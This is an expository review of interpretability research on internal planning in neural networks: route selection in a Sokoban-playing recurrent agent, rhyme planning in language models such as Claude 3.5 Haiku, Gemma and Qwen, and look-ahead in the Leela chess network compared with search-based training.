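Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. They trained new probes on each copy, because the labels depend on how the agent plays at that stage. The probes' accuracy improved mostly early in this period, and the network's ability to improve a plan during five thinking steps also appeared early. Copies whose plans the probes could read more accurately gained more from those steps.

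This fits the idea that the benefit from extra time depends on the plan. But almost everything about a network improves early in training, so the correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions.

Taufeeque and colleagues later used a different training run to track the weights that make competing directions suppress each other. During the first 10 million steps, these weights were close to zero and, if anything, had the opposite effect. They had their final pattern by 19 million steps, so the basic mechanism for choosing a route was in place after less than 1% of training. Over the rest of the two billion steps, the weights mainly grew stronger.

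The DRC's separate memory for each square makes it well suited to storing such a map, but a network without memory can also learn one. Bush and colleagues trained a network with 24 blocks of layers and no hidden state carried between steps. Its box plan became more readable from layer to layer until about the tenth, while its plan for the agent's own movements kept improving until about the sixteenth. Adding arrows changed this network's behaviour too. Like Leela's network, it has to do all its planning within one forward pass. The team describe these results as preliminary.

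### Channels that hold the plan

In their 2025 paper on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues read the network's plan from its hidden state without a probe. The hidden state has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square. The researchers inspected all 96 and sorted them by what high activity on a square seemed to mean.

| Group | Channels | What activity on a square marks |
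|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The direction in which a box will leave the square |
| Agent movement | 10 | The direction in which the agent will leave it |
| Combined paths | 29 | Two or more of these directions |
| Next action | 8 | The move the agent is about to make |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | No clear pattern |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Some of these are short-term channels, which hold moves up to about ten steps away, and others are long-term channels, which hold moves from about ten to fifty steps away. The network needs both kinds when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. A short-term channel holds the first push and a long-term channel holds the second. After the first push, the network transfers the second to a short-term channel.

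The network turns the plan into an action by copying the box arrows into the agent-movement channels, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box it pushes. These channels also fill in the agent's path from one box to the next. The next-action channels then select the arrow on the agent's current square, and pooling spreads it across the board so the final layers can use it. As the agent moves, filters detect the new positions of the agent and the boxes and remove the arrows already used.

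Two tests support these labels. In the first, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what certain channels carried over from the previous step but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Since erasing more channels should do more damage, they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3%. The path channels therefore hold most of the stored information the network needs, although the others contribute something.

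The second test measured how often editing channels directly made the agent take a different action. Editing the box-movement channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases, and editing the agent-movement channels in 53.2%. Editing the next-action channels succeeded in about 99%, as expected for channels so close to the output.

The team argue that probes did worse because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The difference is large for the agent's movements (53.2% against 20.7%) but small for the boxes (86.3% against 82.5%), where the margins of error overlap.

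### Two equal routes through a small grid

The hidden state at each step depends on the previous one through 3 × 3 filters called kernels. A kernel that connects a channel to itself can copy activity from one square to a neighboring square. Taufeeque and colleagues found that many kernels do this in the direction of the channel's arrow or in reverse, and they call these plan extension kernels.

A simplified example shows how these kernels produce a route. The grid below is a patch of open floor, with a box on A and a target on I. The patch has enough room around it for the agent to get behind the box.

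| | | |
|---|---|---|
| A (box) | B | C |
| D | E | F |
| G | H | I (target) |

The box can go down to G and then right, or right to C and then down. Both routes take four pushes.

1. **Starting points.** Filters that respond to the picture of the board detect the box and mark A with both "down" and "right". They also detect the target and mark the squares from which a push would reach it, "right" on H and "down" on F.
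2. **Extending forward.** The "down" arrow on A spreads to D, and the "right" arrow on A spreads to B.
3. **Extending backward.** At the same time, the "right" arrow on H spreads back to G, and the "down" arrow on F spreads back to C.
4. **Turning.** Other kernels carry activity from a channel for one direction to a channel for another. They connect "down" on D to "right" on G, and "right" on B to "down" on C. Both routes are now complete.
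5. **Stopping.** The arrow on H would also spread onto I and beyond. The target and the board contribute negative values there, which cancel it.
6. **Selecting.** A now has two arrows, but the agent can push the box in only one direction. The short-term channels for different directions subtract from each other on the same square, so the stronger arrow weakens the other more than the other weakens it.

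The last step can break a tie between equal routes because the weights are slightly asymmetrical. Suppose, using invented weights, that in each round "down" becomes 1.5 times its own value minus 0.6 times the value of "right", while "right" becomes 1.4 times its own value minus 0.6 times the value of "down". If both start at the same positive value, "down" pulls ahead. In the real network too, "down" reinforces itself more strongly than "right" does.

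| Round | "Down" on A | "Right" on A |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.63 | below zero |

After four rounds only "down" remains. The extension kernels then strengthen the rest of that route, while the other route fades. Taufeeque and colleagues saw the same thing in a level with two equally good routes. Both were visible during the agent's first step, and by the end of the second step the network had chosen one at the box's square. When they removed the kernels connecting the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

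Now suppose that H is a wall. The route from A down to G turns right and runs into H, which puts a negative value in the "right" channel. The extension kernels pass negative values along a path just as they pass positive ones, so this value travels back through G and D to A. There it weakens "down", and the network selects "right" despite the bias in the weights. The network thus backs out of a dead end using the same kernels that build a path, rather than a separate procedure.

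In one 20 × 20 level, for example, the path growing back from the target reaches a fork. The kernels that continue a path in a straight line are stronger than those that turn it, so the path goes straight on, turns at one wall and stops at another. A negative value then spreads back to the fork, and the other branch grows until it meets the path coming from the box. When the researchers made the values at the second wall positive, the network kept the first branch and planned a route through the wall.

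They also ran this test on cases from 512 levels. In each case, an arrow lost more than half its strength in one step, just after a neighbouring square turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. A lower figure is expected for the short-term channels because their arrows also weaken when they lose to another direction. The test shows that negative values cause many of these losses, but it doesn't measure how many of the network's changes of plan happen this way.

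### Longer paths and other training runs

A 3 × 3 kernel can move activity only one square at a time. The DRC extends its paths by more than one square per step by using several channels for the same direction in different layers and running all the layers three times per step. On the 20 × 20 level, its paths had grown 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within four steps.

On much larger boards, the arrows fade before the two ends of the path can meet. In one 40 × 40 level, the plan could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. This fading would explain why strengthening the kernels lets the network solve larger levels. In their main text, Taufeeque and colleagues say they strengthened the kernels by a factor of 1.4 for the 40 × 40 level. But in their appendix, they report that 1.2 was enough, and that at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop while activity elsewhere on the board became chaotic.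 So 1.2 is probably the correct figure.

This experiment supports the account of fading paths, but it does not isolate the extension kernels, because the team scaled up all the kernels that update the hidden state from its earlier values. Strengthening only the path-channel kernels worked less well, and the team does not explain why.

The same structure appeared in four more networks trained from different random starting weights. An automatic method labelled the channels by how well each predicted later moves. All the networks had short-term and long-term path channels, in roughly similar numbers, and kernels that extended paths in both directions. Most also had the pattern of weights in which directions suppress each other. The DRC therefore seems to learn this method reliably, although the ablation and intervention results come from the original network.

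### Whether the DRC searches

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search, by which they meant evaluating several plans and selecting the best. They had seen the decoded plan for a box change from one route to another, but had not found two plans represented at once or any comparison between them.

The researchers also looked for values attached to plans. A probe on a whole layer could recover the network's prediction of its future reward almost perfectly. But the probe may just have counted the squares that the agent planned to cross, since each step reduces the reward. Probes on single squares were less accurate, and the researchers saw no sign that these probes were detecting the values of different plans.

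Bush and colleagues watched plans form and reached a different conclusion. They describe the network's method as resembling a bidirectional search that extends many paths in parallel, and give examples in which the network appears to evaluate a route and reject it. In one, the network first plans to push a box down a corridor that the box would block, then switches to a longer route a few ticks later. In others, it plans to send two boxes to the same target before redirecting one of them. The network also formed plans on boards that did not contain the agent.

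These examples come from levels that the team designed to make planning visible. Also, a plan can improve without the network evaluating its outcome. For example, in the corridor levels from the intervention experiments, the network may never represent that the corridor would be blocked. A conflict between the agent's path through the entrance and the arrow for pushing a box there could be enough to change the plan. The success of adding a single arrow at the entrance fits this explanation.

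The 2025 findings provide much of what was missing the year before. They show that the network represents two routes for a box at once, and that suppression between directions selects one. This is better evidence of selection inside a network than the chess studies offer. In the DRC, one route suppresses the other in the hidden state, before the network chooses an action, whereas Leela's candidate moves may compete only when the policy head converts scores to probabilities.

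Researchers still dispute whether the network evaluates its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues now compare the strength of an arrow to a value, an estimate of how good it would be to push the box that way. Targets raise the strength, obstacles lower it, and the kernels carry both effects along the path. This is part of their case for calling the DRC a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself selects actions by optimizing for an internal objective.

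But the strength of an arrow does not reflect the length of the path, even though every step reduces the reward. The team showed this with a level in which a box could reach its target by a route of 7 squares or one of 13. They started the network with most of both routes already in its hidden state, leaving a gap of two squares in each. The network chose the longer route because the straight kernels gave its straight final section a stronger signal. When the team widened the gap in the longer route to three squares, the network chose the shorter one.

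The DRC normally selects short routes without needing to compare lengths, because short routes are usually complete sooner and a complete route suppresses its rivals. This may also explain why the 2024 search for plan values failed. It was a search for numbers related to expected reward, which depends on the number of steps, but the strengths that decide between routes do not depend on that number.

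A preference for whichever route connects first could also explain why the network sometimes keeps its plan when a shorter route opens. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route, the plan changed in all five of their examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it changed in only three of five. They suggest that the network treats some routes as complete and stops looking for others. Suppression would have this effect, because an established route would weaken a new one before it could connect.

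Whether the DRC searches therefore depends on what counts as evaluating a predicted outcome. The definition allows rough evaluation, and the network distinguishes routes that reach the target from routes that hit a wall. By that standard, it does a simple path search for each box. No experiment has shown it comparing complete solutions to a level, in which the order of the pushes matters and one box can block another.

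### What the account leaves out

Coordinating the boxes is the hardest part of many Sokoban levels, and the explanation of the network's planning is weakest here. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot say how the network decides when to switch. The suppression they found acts between directions on a single square, so it does not by itself explain how the network assigns boxes to targets.

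The DRC does not always assign each box its own target. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level in which the agent tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target. The network resolves this kind of conflict in the examples of Bush and colleagues, and it is unknown why it fails to do so in this level.

Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also make the network choose another plan for no apparent reason. The channel labels are incomplete. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activity from the objects on the board and the agent's later moves, the correlation was 66% for box-movement channels and about 50% for the agent-movement and combined ones. They regard these figures as lower bounds because a simple linear prediction cannot capture routes that the network considered and then rejected.

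## How language models prepare a rhyme before writing the line

Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Like Leela's network and the DRC, they sometimes represent a later output before they produce it. Most of the evidence comes from rhyming couplets. In the best-known example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

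A model could write this second line in two ways. It could improvise, writing six plausible words about hunger and only then looking for a word that fits the sentence and rhymes with "grab it". Or it could choose "rabbit" first and then pick other words that lead to it. The finished line looks the same either way. Couplets make a good test because researchers know roughly where the rhyme will come and what it will sound like, while the words before it can vary.

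Planning a rhyme has two parts. In forward planning, the model represents the rhyme word, or its sound, before writing it. In backward planning, that representation shapes the words leading up to the rhyme. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines both causally. The representation must cause the model to write both the target word and the words that prepare for it. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) likewise counts backward planning as successful only if the words leading up to the target make it more likely.

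Hanna and Ameisen illustrate the difference with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But it would write "is" either way, so there is no backward planning. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", by contrast, the choice of "an" depends on the noun that follows. Backward planning is the part that corresponds to look-ahead in chess, where a later move must help determine the present one.

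### Reading later words from a model

Early studies tested only whether later words could be read from a model's activations. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tried to predict what the 28-layer model GPT-J-6B would write beyond the next token from the activations of a single token. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", for example, the next token is "New" and the one after it is "York".

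Their best method copied the activations into a separate run of the model, after a short artificial prompt trained to make the model output the later tokens. At the best layer, it predicted the token after next correctly more than 48% of the time. A baseline that guessed each token from the previous one was right 20.1% of the time. They tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, so the text was probably more predictable than usual.

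If a probe can predict a later word from a model's activations, that is weak evidence that the model planned the word. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its later outputs, although the model needs only the previous number to write each one.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, asked why models hold information that helps later. They compared two explanations:

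- **Pre-caching:** the model computes something that does not help with the next token because it will help with a later one.
- **Breadcrumbs:** the model computes what it needs for the next token, and the result happens to be useful later too.

Ordinary training adjusts the computation at each token to reduce errors at that token and at later tokens that use the computation. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models in which errors at later tokens did not adjust the computation at earlier ones. These models could still use their earlier computations, but training never rewarded them for preparing for later tokens.

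In an artificial task, some answers required a sum of sines of the previous ten numbers. The efficient method is to compute each sine when its number arrives, before it is needed. In one version of the task, an ordinary model had an error of 0.003, while a myopic model had an error of 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. So transformers can learn to prepare for later tokens when a task requires it.

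On ordinary text, a myopic model the size of GPT-2 had a loss of 3.40, only slightly above the 3.28 of a normally trained one. A model that could not use earlier tokens at all had a loss of 5.33, so most of the benefit of earlier computation came from breadcrumbs. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) add a third explanation in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that helps at one position may also appear at others where it has no immediate use. How far ahead the information extends also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the information mostly concerned the next few tokens in text generated from a formal grammar, but extended further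 in path-finding problems.

### A rhyme word at the line break

In 2025, Anthropic published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that both read and changed the model's representation of the rhyme word. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that approximates the model's feed-forward blocks with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then traced the output "rabbit" back to the features that had contributed to it.

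They expected to find improvisation, with information about sound and meaning coming together at the end of the line. Instead, important features were active on the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line. The graph suggests this sequence:

1. On "it", at the end of the first line, features for that sound become active.
2. On the newline, these activate features for two words that would rhyme, "rabbit" and "habit".
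3. At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features activate others that make the model write "rabbit" next.

The "rabbit" features also affected the middle of the line. The researchers traced the word "like" and found that these features, on the newline, had activated a group of features for comparisons, which are normally active before phrases such as "like a". Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the line to "His hunger was a powerful habit", which ends with the other candidate and contains no comparison. This is direct evidence of backward planning, because the words before the rhyme changed to suit the new target.

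In another experiment, the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green", which they had found in a different poem. They made this change at one token at a time, and the final word changed only when that token was the newline. The published result covers a single poem.

To test more poems, the researchers injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem began with the moon casting "its gentle light", and without injection the model's second line ended in "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". With "rabbit", it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Both lines lead sensibly to the injected word, though neither rhymes with the first line, so the model was not simply choosing a rhyme when it reached the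 end.

The success rate shows that Haiku can write towards a word represented at the newline, but not how often it does so without intervention. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. Nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment because neither the model nor the transcoder is public. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) also notes that the study doesn't report how strong the steering was or how probable the injected words were without steering.

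### Improvising the same couplet

A much smaller model can finish the carrot couplet without planning. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the same first line to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. It answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They then searched for features that passed two tests:

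- **Future-token encoding:** the feature directly promotes a particular later token.
- **Precursor influence:** subtracting the feature at an earlier position changes the next token and at least one other token on the way, and removes the later token from the text.

Under this definition, a feature that passes both tests is evidence of planning. If the feature encodes the later token but has an effect only just before that token appears, the model is improvising. None of the features in the carrot couplet passed both tests. Features for "habit" had an effect only at the final step, where information about the sound combined with the idea of compulsion in "had to grab".

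The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to write code that sorted a list of pairs by their second element, which required a comma after the list's name and, several tokens later, the index 1. A feature promoting "1" was already active before the comma. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and never wrote the index. In the 60 programming tasks they selected, the model switched between planning and improvisation, sometimes from one token to the next.

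These strict criteria could miss a model that fixes the sound of the rhyme in advance and chooses the word later. A feature for the sound "-it" might not strongly promote any particular word, so it could fail the first test even if it shaped the whole line. The result for Gemma-2-2B is good evidence that the model didn't plan the word "habit", but weaker evidence that it didn't prepare for the sound.

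### Whether the line leads up to the rhyme

Maar and colleagues looked for the sound instead of a particular word. They tested 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, using ten families of rhymes such as "-ing" and "-ight". For each pair of families, they proceeded as follows:

1. Run the model on 85 first lines from each family and record the activations at the last word or the newline.
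2. Subtract one family's average from the other's and multiply the difference by 1.5.
3. Add the result at that one token in a new first line, then let the model write the second line.

When a first line ended in "wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards an "-ight" rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, steered lines had the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines had the correct one. Steering worked much less well only in the models that were worst at rhyming.

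Changing the rhyme this way does not prove that the model planned it. Steering at the last word of the first line may have much the same effect as replacing that word. A model that improvises, using that word only when it reaches the end of the second line, would then also produce the new rhyme.

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked each model to supply the missing word. For example, they gave a model "And stood for years, enduring every" without the preceding line about a brick. If the remaining words lead towards a rhyme with "brick", the model should supply one more often than by chance. All 23 models did so. Lines written under steering also led to their new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines did to theirs.

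So the words before a rhyme contain some information about it, even in small models. The test does not show how early that preparation starts. In the example from Gemma2 9B, both versions begin with "Soaring above". Some of the effect could come from the subject of the poem. A first line that ends in "night" is often about the night, and staying on that subject may make "light" or "bright" more likely in the second line even if the model never planned a rhyme.

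Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in couplets by Qwen-3, a family of models that Maar and colleagues had also tested. They used five versions with up to 14 billion parameters. The largest rhymed correctly in about 60% of couplets. Tracing its features suggested that it handles most rhymes late:

1. The model begins the second line with little sign of planning.
2. Towards the end, features for "near the end of a line" become active.
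3. These direct attention to the end of the first line, and features for its sound move from there into the second line.
4. The sound features raise the probability of words that rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen then steered the features at the end of the first line, suppressing its rhyme sound and adding the sound from another couplet. The larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which Hanna and Ameisen count as forward planning. Steering also changed some of the words before the rhyme.

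To test whether the words changed by steering made the new rhyme more likely, the researchers removed the last word from second lines written with and without steering. They then had the model finish both versions while steering it towards the new rhyme, and it was equally likely to produce that rhyme after either. When the model finished the steered lines without further steering, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The changed wording therefore did little to favour the new rhyme.

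These results conflict less than they seem to. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the wording of the second could point to a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer it, so the model had direct information about the rhyme whichever wording it received. The wording may contain a hint that makes little difference when better information is available. The studies also used different baselines, as Maar and colleagues compared the result with chance, while Hanna and Ameisen compared the new wording with the old.

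Both studies found backward planning over short distances. When Maar and colleagues steered 23 models toward a different answer to a question, all of them changed the article before the answer, for example from "an eye" to "a heart". In Hanna and Ameisen's tests, only the largest Qwen-3 model reliably wrote "an" where the upcoming noun required it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". The larger models had features for "accountant" and similar words that raised the probability of "an", mostly by activating other features for choosing the article.

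Something similar happened in a few Qwen-3 couplets. For example, a feature for "night" became active a few words early and helped produce the phrase "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen injected such features into simple stories, the larger models sometimes wrote whole phrases that led to the target word, such as "had a recurring dream". But few outputs contained the target word, adapted the preceding words to it and also made sense.

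### Where the model keeps the rhyme

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the places where a probe can detect the coming rhyme with the places that affect it. They tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the rhyme much better from the newline than from the first word of the second line. For text in general, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

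They then used activation patching on pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied activations from the "fear" version into the "fright" version at one token and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". The table shows how often the rhyme changed when they replaced the activations in every layer. Each figure is based on 100 lines.

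| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models, only Gemma-3 27B made substantial use of the newline. The others took the rhyme from the last word of the first line, even when a probe could also read it from the newline. As in the chess studies, a successful probe did not show that the network used the information there.

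Ma and Rui patched Gemma-3 27B one layer at a time and found that the rhyme depended on the last word in early layers and on the newline in later ones. The last word's effect fell sharply around layer 30, and the newline's effect peaked at 63% at layer 33. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 account for most of the transfer from the last word to the newline. When Ma and Rui changed only the information these heads carried between the two, the rhyme changed in 57% of lines. The experiments used only five pairs of first lines, and the margin of error on the 63% runs from 48% to 78%.

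Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the newline worked well in Gemma3 27B. The only other models where it had a strong effect were the two versions of Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. In the instruction-tuned version, two attention heads carry much of the rhyme information into the second line. In four examples, replacing their outputs with those from a steered run reproduced between 59% and 93% of the effect of steering. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually make a difference only near its end.

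Even in Gemma-3 27B, the newline may hold only the rhyme sound, not a word the model has already chosen. Ma and Rui's prompts supplied the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so their experiment could not show whether the model would have changed the opening to suit the rhyme. They found a place where information about the rhyme affects the output, which supports forward planning but does not establish backward planning.

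Jacopin looked for the newline effect in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. An earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), had reported that Anthropic's result replicated in two of them, because steering worked at only one token. According to a later correction, this token was the last in the prompt, right before the rhyme. Steering there can push the model directly towards a word without any planning.

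In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin had the models write the whole last line of a four-line poem while steering them at the newline before it. In one experiment, steering Gemma 2 2B towards "around" made that the first word of 703 of 720 lines but did not change the rhyme, typically producing lines like "Around the beach he soon found out."

When Jacopin excluded lines that contained the injected word, "around", the number of lines ending in the injected rhyme fell from 17 to zero under steering. With those lines included, the number rose from 21 to 38, which could have looked like a small success.

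Steering can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong features. Jacopin therefore replaced all the activations at the newline in Gemma 2 2B with those from a poem whose previous line ended in a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment could have detected an effect of about 1.4%. The result is strong evidence that the newline does not determine the rhyme in this model, and agrees with what Ma and Rui found in other small models.

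### Why the verdicts differ

The studies counted different things as a plan and intervened in different ways.

| Study | What they looked for | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A particular word at the newline | Suppress or inject its features | Haiku plans in at least some poems |
| Nainani and colleagues | A particular later token that shapes the tokens before it | Suppress its features | Gemma-2-2B improvises the couplet |
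| Maar and colleagues | A rhyme sound at the end of the first line | Add an average difference | All 23 models plan to some degree |
| Hanna and Ameisen | A rhyme sound, and wording that makes it likelier | Suppress and inject sound features | Qwen-3 plans forward but hardly backward |
| Ma and Rui | The token from which the rhyme affects the output | Patch activations | Only Gemma-3 27B uses the newline |
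| Jacopin | A rhyme at the newline | Inject features and patch activations | No newline plan found in small models |

Researchers find planning much more easily when they look for a planned sound than when they look for a planned word. The first line supplies the sound, so the model only has to carry it forward or look it up again. To plan a word, the model also has to choose one that suits the poem. By Maar and colleagues' standard, even models with 1 billion parameters plan, while Nainani and colleagues found only improvisation in a larger model.

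Intervening at the newline is more informative than intervening at the last word of the first line, because the newline does not itself specify a rhyme. Steering the last word works in nearly every model, but its effect is hard to distinguish from that of changing the input. A model does not have to store its plan at the newline, however, so if patching there has no effect, the model may be improvising, or it may be using information at the last word to prepare the line.

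The method of finding features can also affect the result. Anthropic's researchers traced features back from the word the model wrote, so they could find ones that acted many tokens earlier. Jacopin had no such tool for the open transcoders and chose features by the words they promote directly. Such features tend to affect the next token. In one model, replacing a single injected feature raised the injected word's probability from 3.5 times its original value to 33,860 times, which was still below 1%.

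Comparisons between models have a similar problem. Maar and colleagues multiplied every steering vector by 1.5, but Jacopin found that the vectors were about 29 times longer in Gemma 2 2B than in Llama 3.2 1B. The same multiplier can therefore disturb one model slightly and another heavily.

Size explains some of the differences, since larger models generally rhyme better and show stronger signs of planning. But it does not explain why Gemma-3 27B uses the newline and Llama-3 70B does not. Results from the open models also cannot settle what happens in Haiku, where the evidence that a particular word shapes the whole line is strongest. In the open models, the best-supported form of backward planning covers only the last few words.

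### How rhyming differs from choosing a move

Preparing a rhyme is simpler than looking ahead in chess or Sokoban, because the target is a single word. A model can identify from the first line that "rabbit" rhymes and suits a poem about a carrot, without working out the second line. But in the knight puzzle, the rook's move to h4 is good only because of what happens before it, including the opponent's capture.

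A writer can also work most target words into the end of a line. Haiku wrote sensible lines that ended in "green" and "rabbit" after a first line that called for neither. In chess, the opponent can refute a plan, and in Sokoban, one wrong push can make a plan impossible to complete. Checking whether a planned sequence works is therefore more useful for a network that plays these games.

Haiku had two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", but the experiments do not show that it drafted a line for each and compared the results. It could have chosen the word with the stronger activation, based on its sound and meaning. Taufeeque and colleagues count a process as search only if it evaluates predicted outcomes, and a model can write a couplet without doing that.

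Language models also have more opportunities to compute than Leela's network, which has to choose its move in one forward pass. A language model runs once for every token and can draw on activations from all the earlier tokens, so it can begin a line before choosing the rhyme, as Qwen-3 usually seems to do. The DRC is more like a language model in this respect, since it can improve its plan as it moves.

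The training data differ as well. Leela learned from the results of a search, while language models first learn from text that no search produced. A poet may have chosen the rhyme first, but the model sees only the finished words. Planning can still help the model, because expecting "rabbit" makes "like a" easier to predict.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this form of training does little to encourage planning backwards, because the model always sees the correct earlier words, as in the star-graph experiments. If it fails to predict "an" before "accountant", the text still contains "an", so the mistake does not make the next word harder to predict. They expect reinforcement learning on text the model has written itself to encourage more planning, because the model then has to continue from its own mistakes.

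## What internal look-ahead shows about distillation and about networks without search

Leela's network learned by distillation from the results of MCTS, and it looks ahead on some puzzles. The evidence counts strongly against the network having copied the procedure of MCTS, but leaves open how much the training targets from that search contributed to the look-ahead.

### Look-ahead without a search as teacher

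Networks that learned in very different ways also represent later moves or words and use them.

| Network | What it learned from | Was a search the teacher? | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | MCTS visit counts and game results | Yes | The 1st move depends on the 3rd and sometimes the 5th |
| DRC (Sokoban) | Reward from its own play | No | A map of future pushes guides the agent, and rival routes compete |
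| Tree path-finder | Correct paths | No | The network works back from the goal to the next step |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Mostly written text | No | A rhyme word chosen early can shape the line before it |
| Maia-3 | Human moves and game results | No | Some heads specialize in knight forks, but no test for later moves |

The DRC is the clearest example of a network that learned to look ahead without being trained to imitate a search. It learned Sokoban from reward alone, and researchers understand its planning better than Leela's. Because look-ahead can arise this way, finding it in Leela does not show where it came from.

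The teacher may still have made a difference. A search often finds sacrifices that a weaker player would miss, and it assigns them most of the target probability. Such targets probably reward look-ahead more often than average players' moves would. But they equally reward any other method of finding the move, because the loss depends only on the final probabilities. Sandmann and colleagues point out that the same training objective produced both Leela's look-ahead and the preference for safe moves that sometimes overrides it.

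### Why Leela's look-ahead is unlike MCTS

In MCTS, each simulation depends on the results of earlier ones. With a 15-layer network, 800 simulations take up to 12,000 layers of computation, while the network alone has only 15 layers to choose a move. It could therefore run at most a much smaller search with much cruder evaluations, not a faithful copy of MCTS.

The mechanism researchers have found inside Leela also works differently from Monte Carlo tree search, which visits positions repeatedly and keeps a running average of the results. The attention head L12H12 copies information from a later move's square to the first move's square in one step.

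Leela also seems to process its candidate moves in parallel, mostly through the separate features that Lin and colleagues found in BT4. MCTS instead shifts its search between candidates as results come in.

A commenter on the forum post by Jenner and colleagues suggested that a network could examine several lines in parallel, much like a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of promising lines at each depth. If Leela did this, it would contain a search learned through gradient descent. The commenter also suggested that a network might learn deeper look-ahead if all its layers shared the same weights, as the repeated layers of a recurrent network do.

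### The missing control

To measure what the search contributed, researchers would have to train networks of the same design and size on different targets:

- **Search:** the visit counts from MCTS.
- **Human moves:** the move that a person played in each position.
- **Game results:** wins, draws and losses from games the network plays against itself without search.

Researchers would then run the same patching, ablation and probing tests on each network. They would have to find the relevant attention heads again each time, because training can put the same function in a different place.

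If all three networks looked ahead equally well, the game itself would be enough to explain Leela's look-ahead. If only the network trained on search results looked ahead, search targets would seem to be necessary, at least for networks of that size. A difference in degree would be harder to interpret, because that network would probably also be the strongest player. Researchers could control for strength by comparing equally strong versions of the networks on puzzles they all solve.

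Human players also look ahead, so training on their moves does not cleanly remove search from the training data. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, suggest that predicting human behaviour might require a process similar to human judgment. If so, a network could learn to plan by imitating people who plan. The network that learned only from game results would therefore be the most informative comparison, although it would generate its own games and so see different positions.

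Including earlier positions in the input creates another problem. Monroe and colleagues found that a small version of Maia-3 predicted 55.4% of human moves when its input included the previous seven positions, but 54.0% when it did not. They suggest that players form plans, which makes their later moves easier to predict from their earlier ones. A network with this history might represent a future move by detecting the player's plan, without calculating the move itself, so the control should leave the history out.

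Two networks that Monroe and colleagues trained are probably the closest match to this control. Both use the Chessformer design, but they differ in more than their targets.

| | Leela-CF | Largest Maia-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 191 million | 79 million |
| Layers | 15 | 8 |
| Games | Leela playing itself with search | People playing blitz on Lichess |
| Target for the move | Distribution of the search's visits | The move the person played |
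| Target for the value | Game result | Game result |
| Told the players' ratings? | No | Yes |

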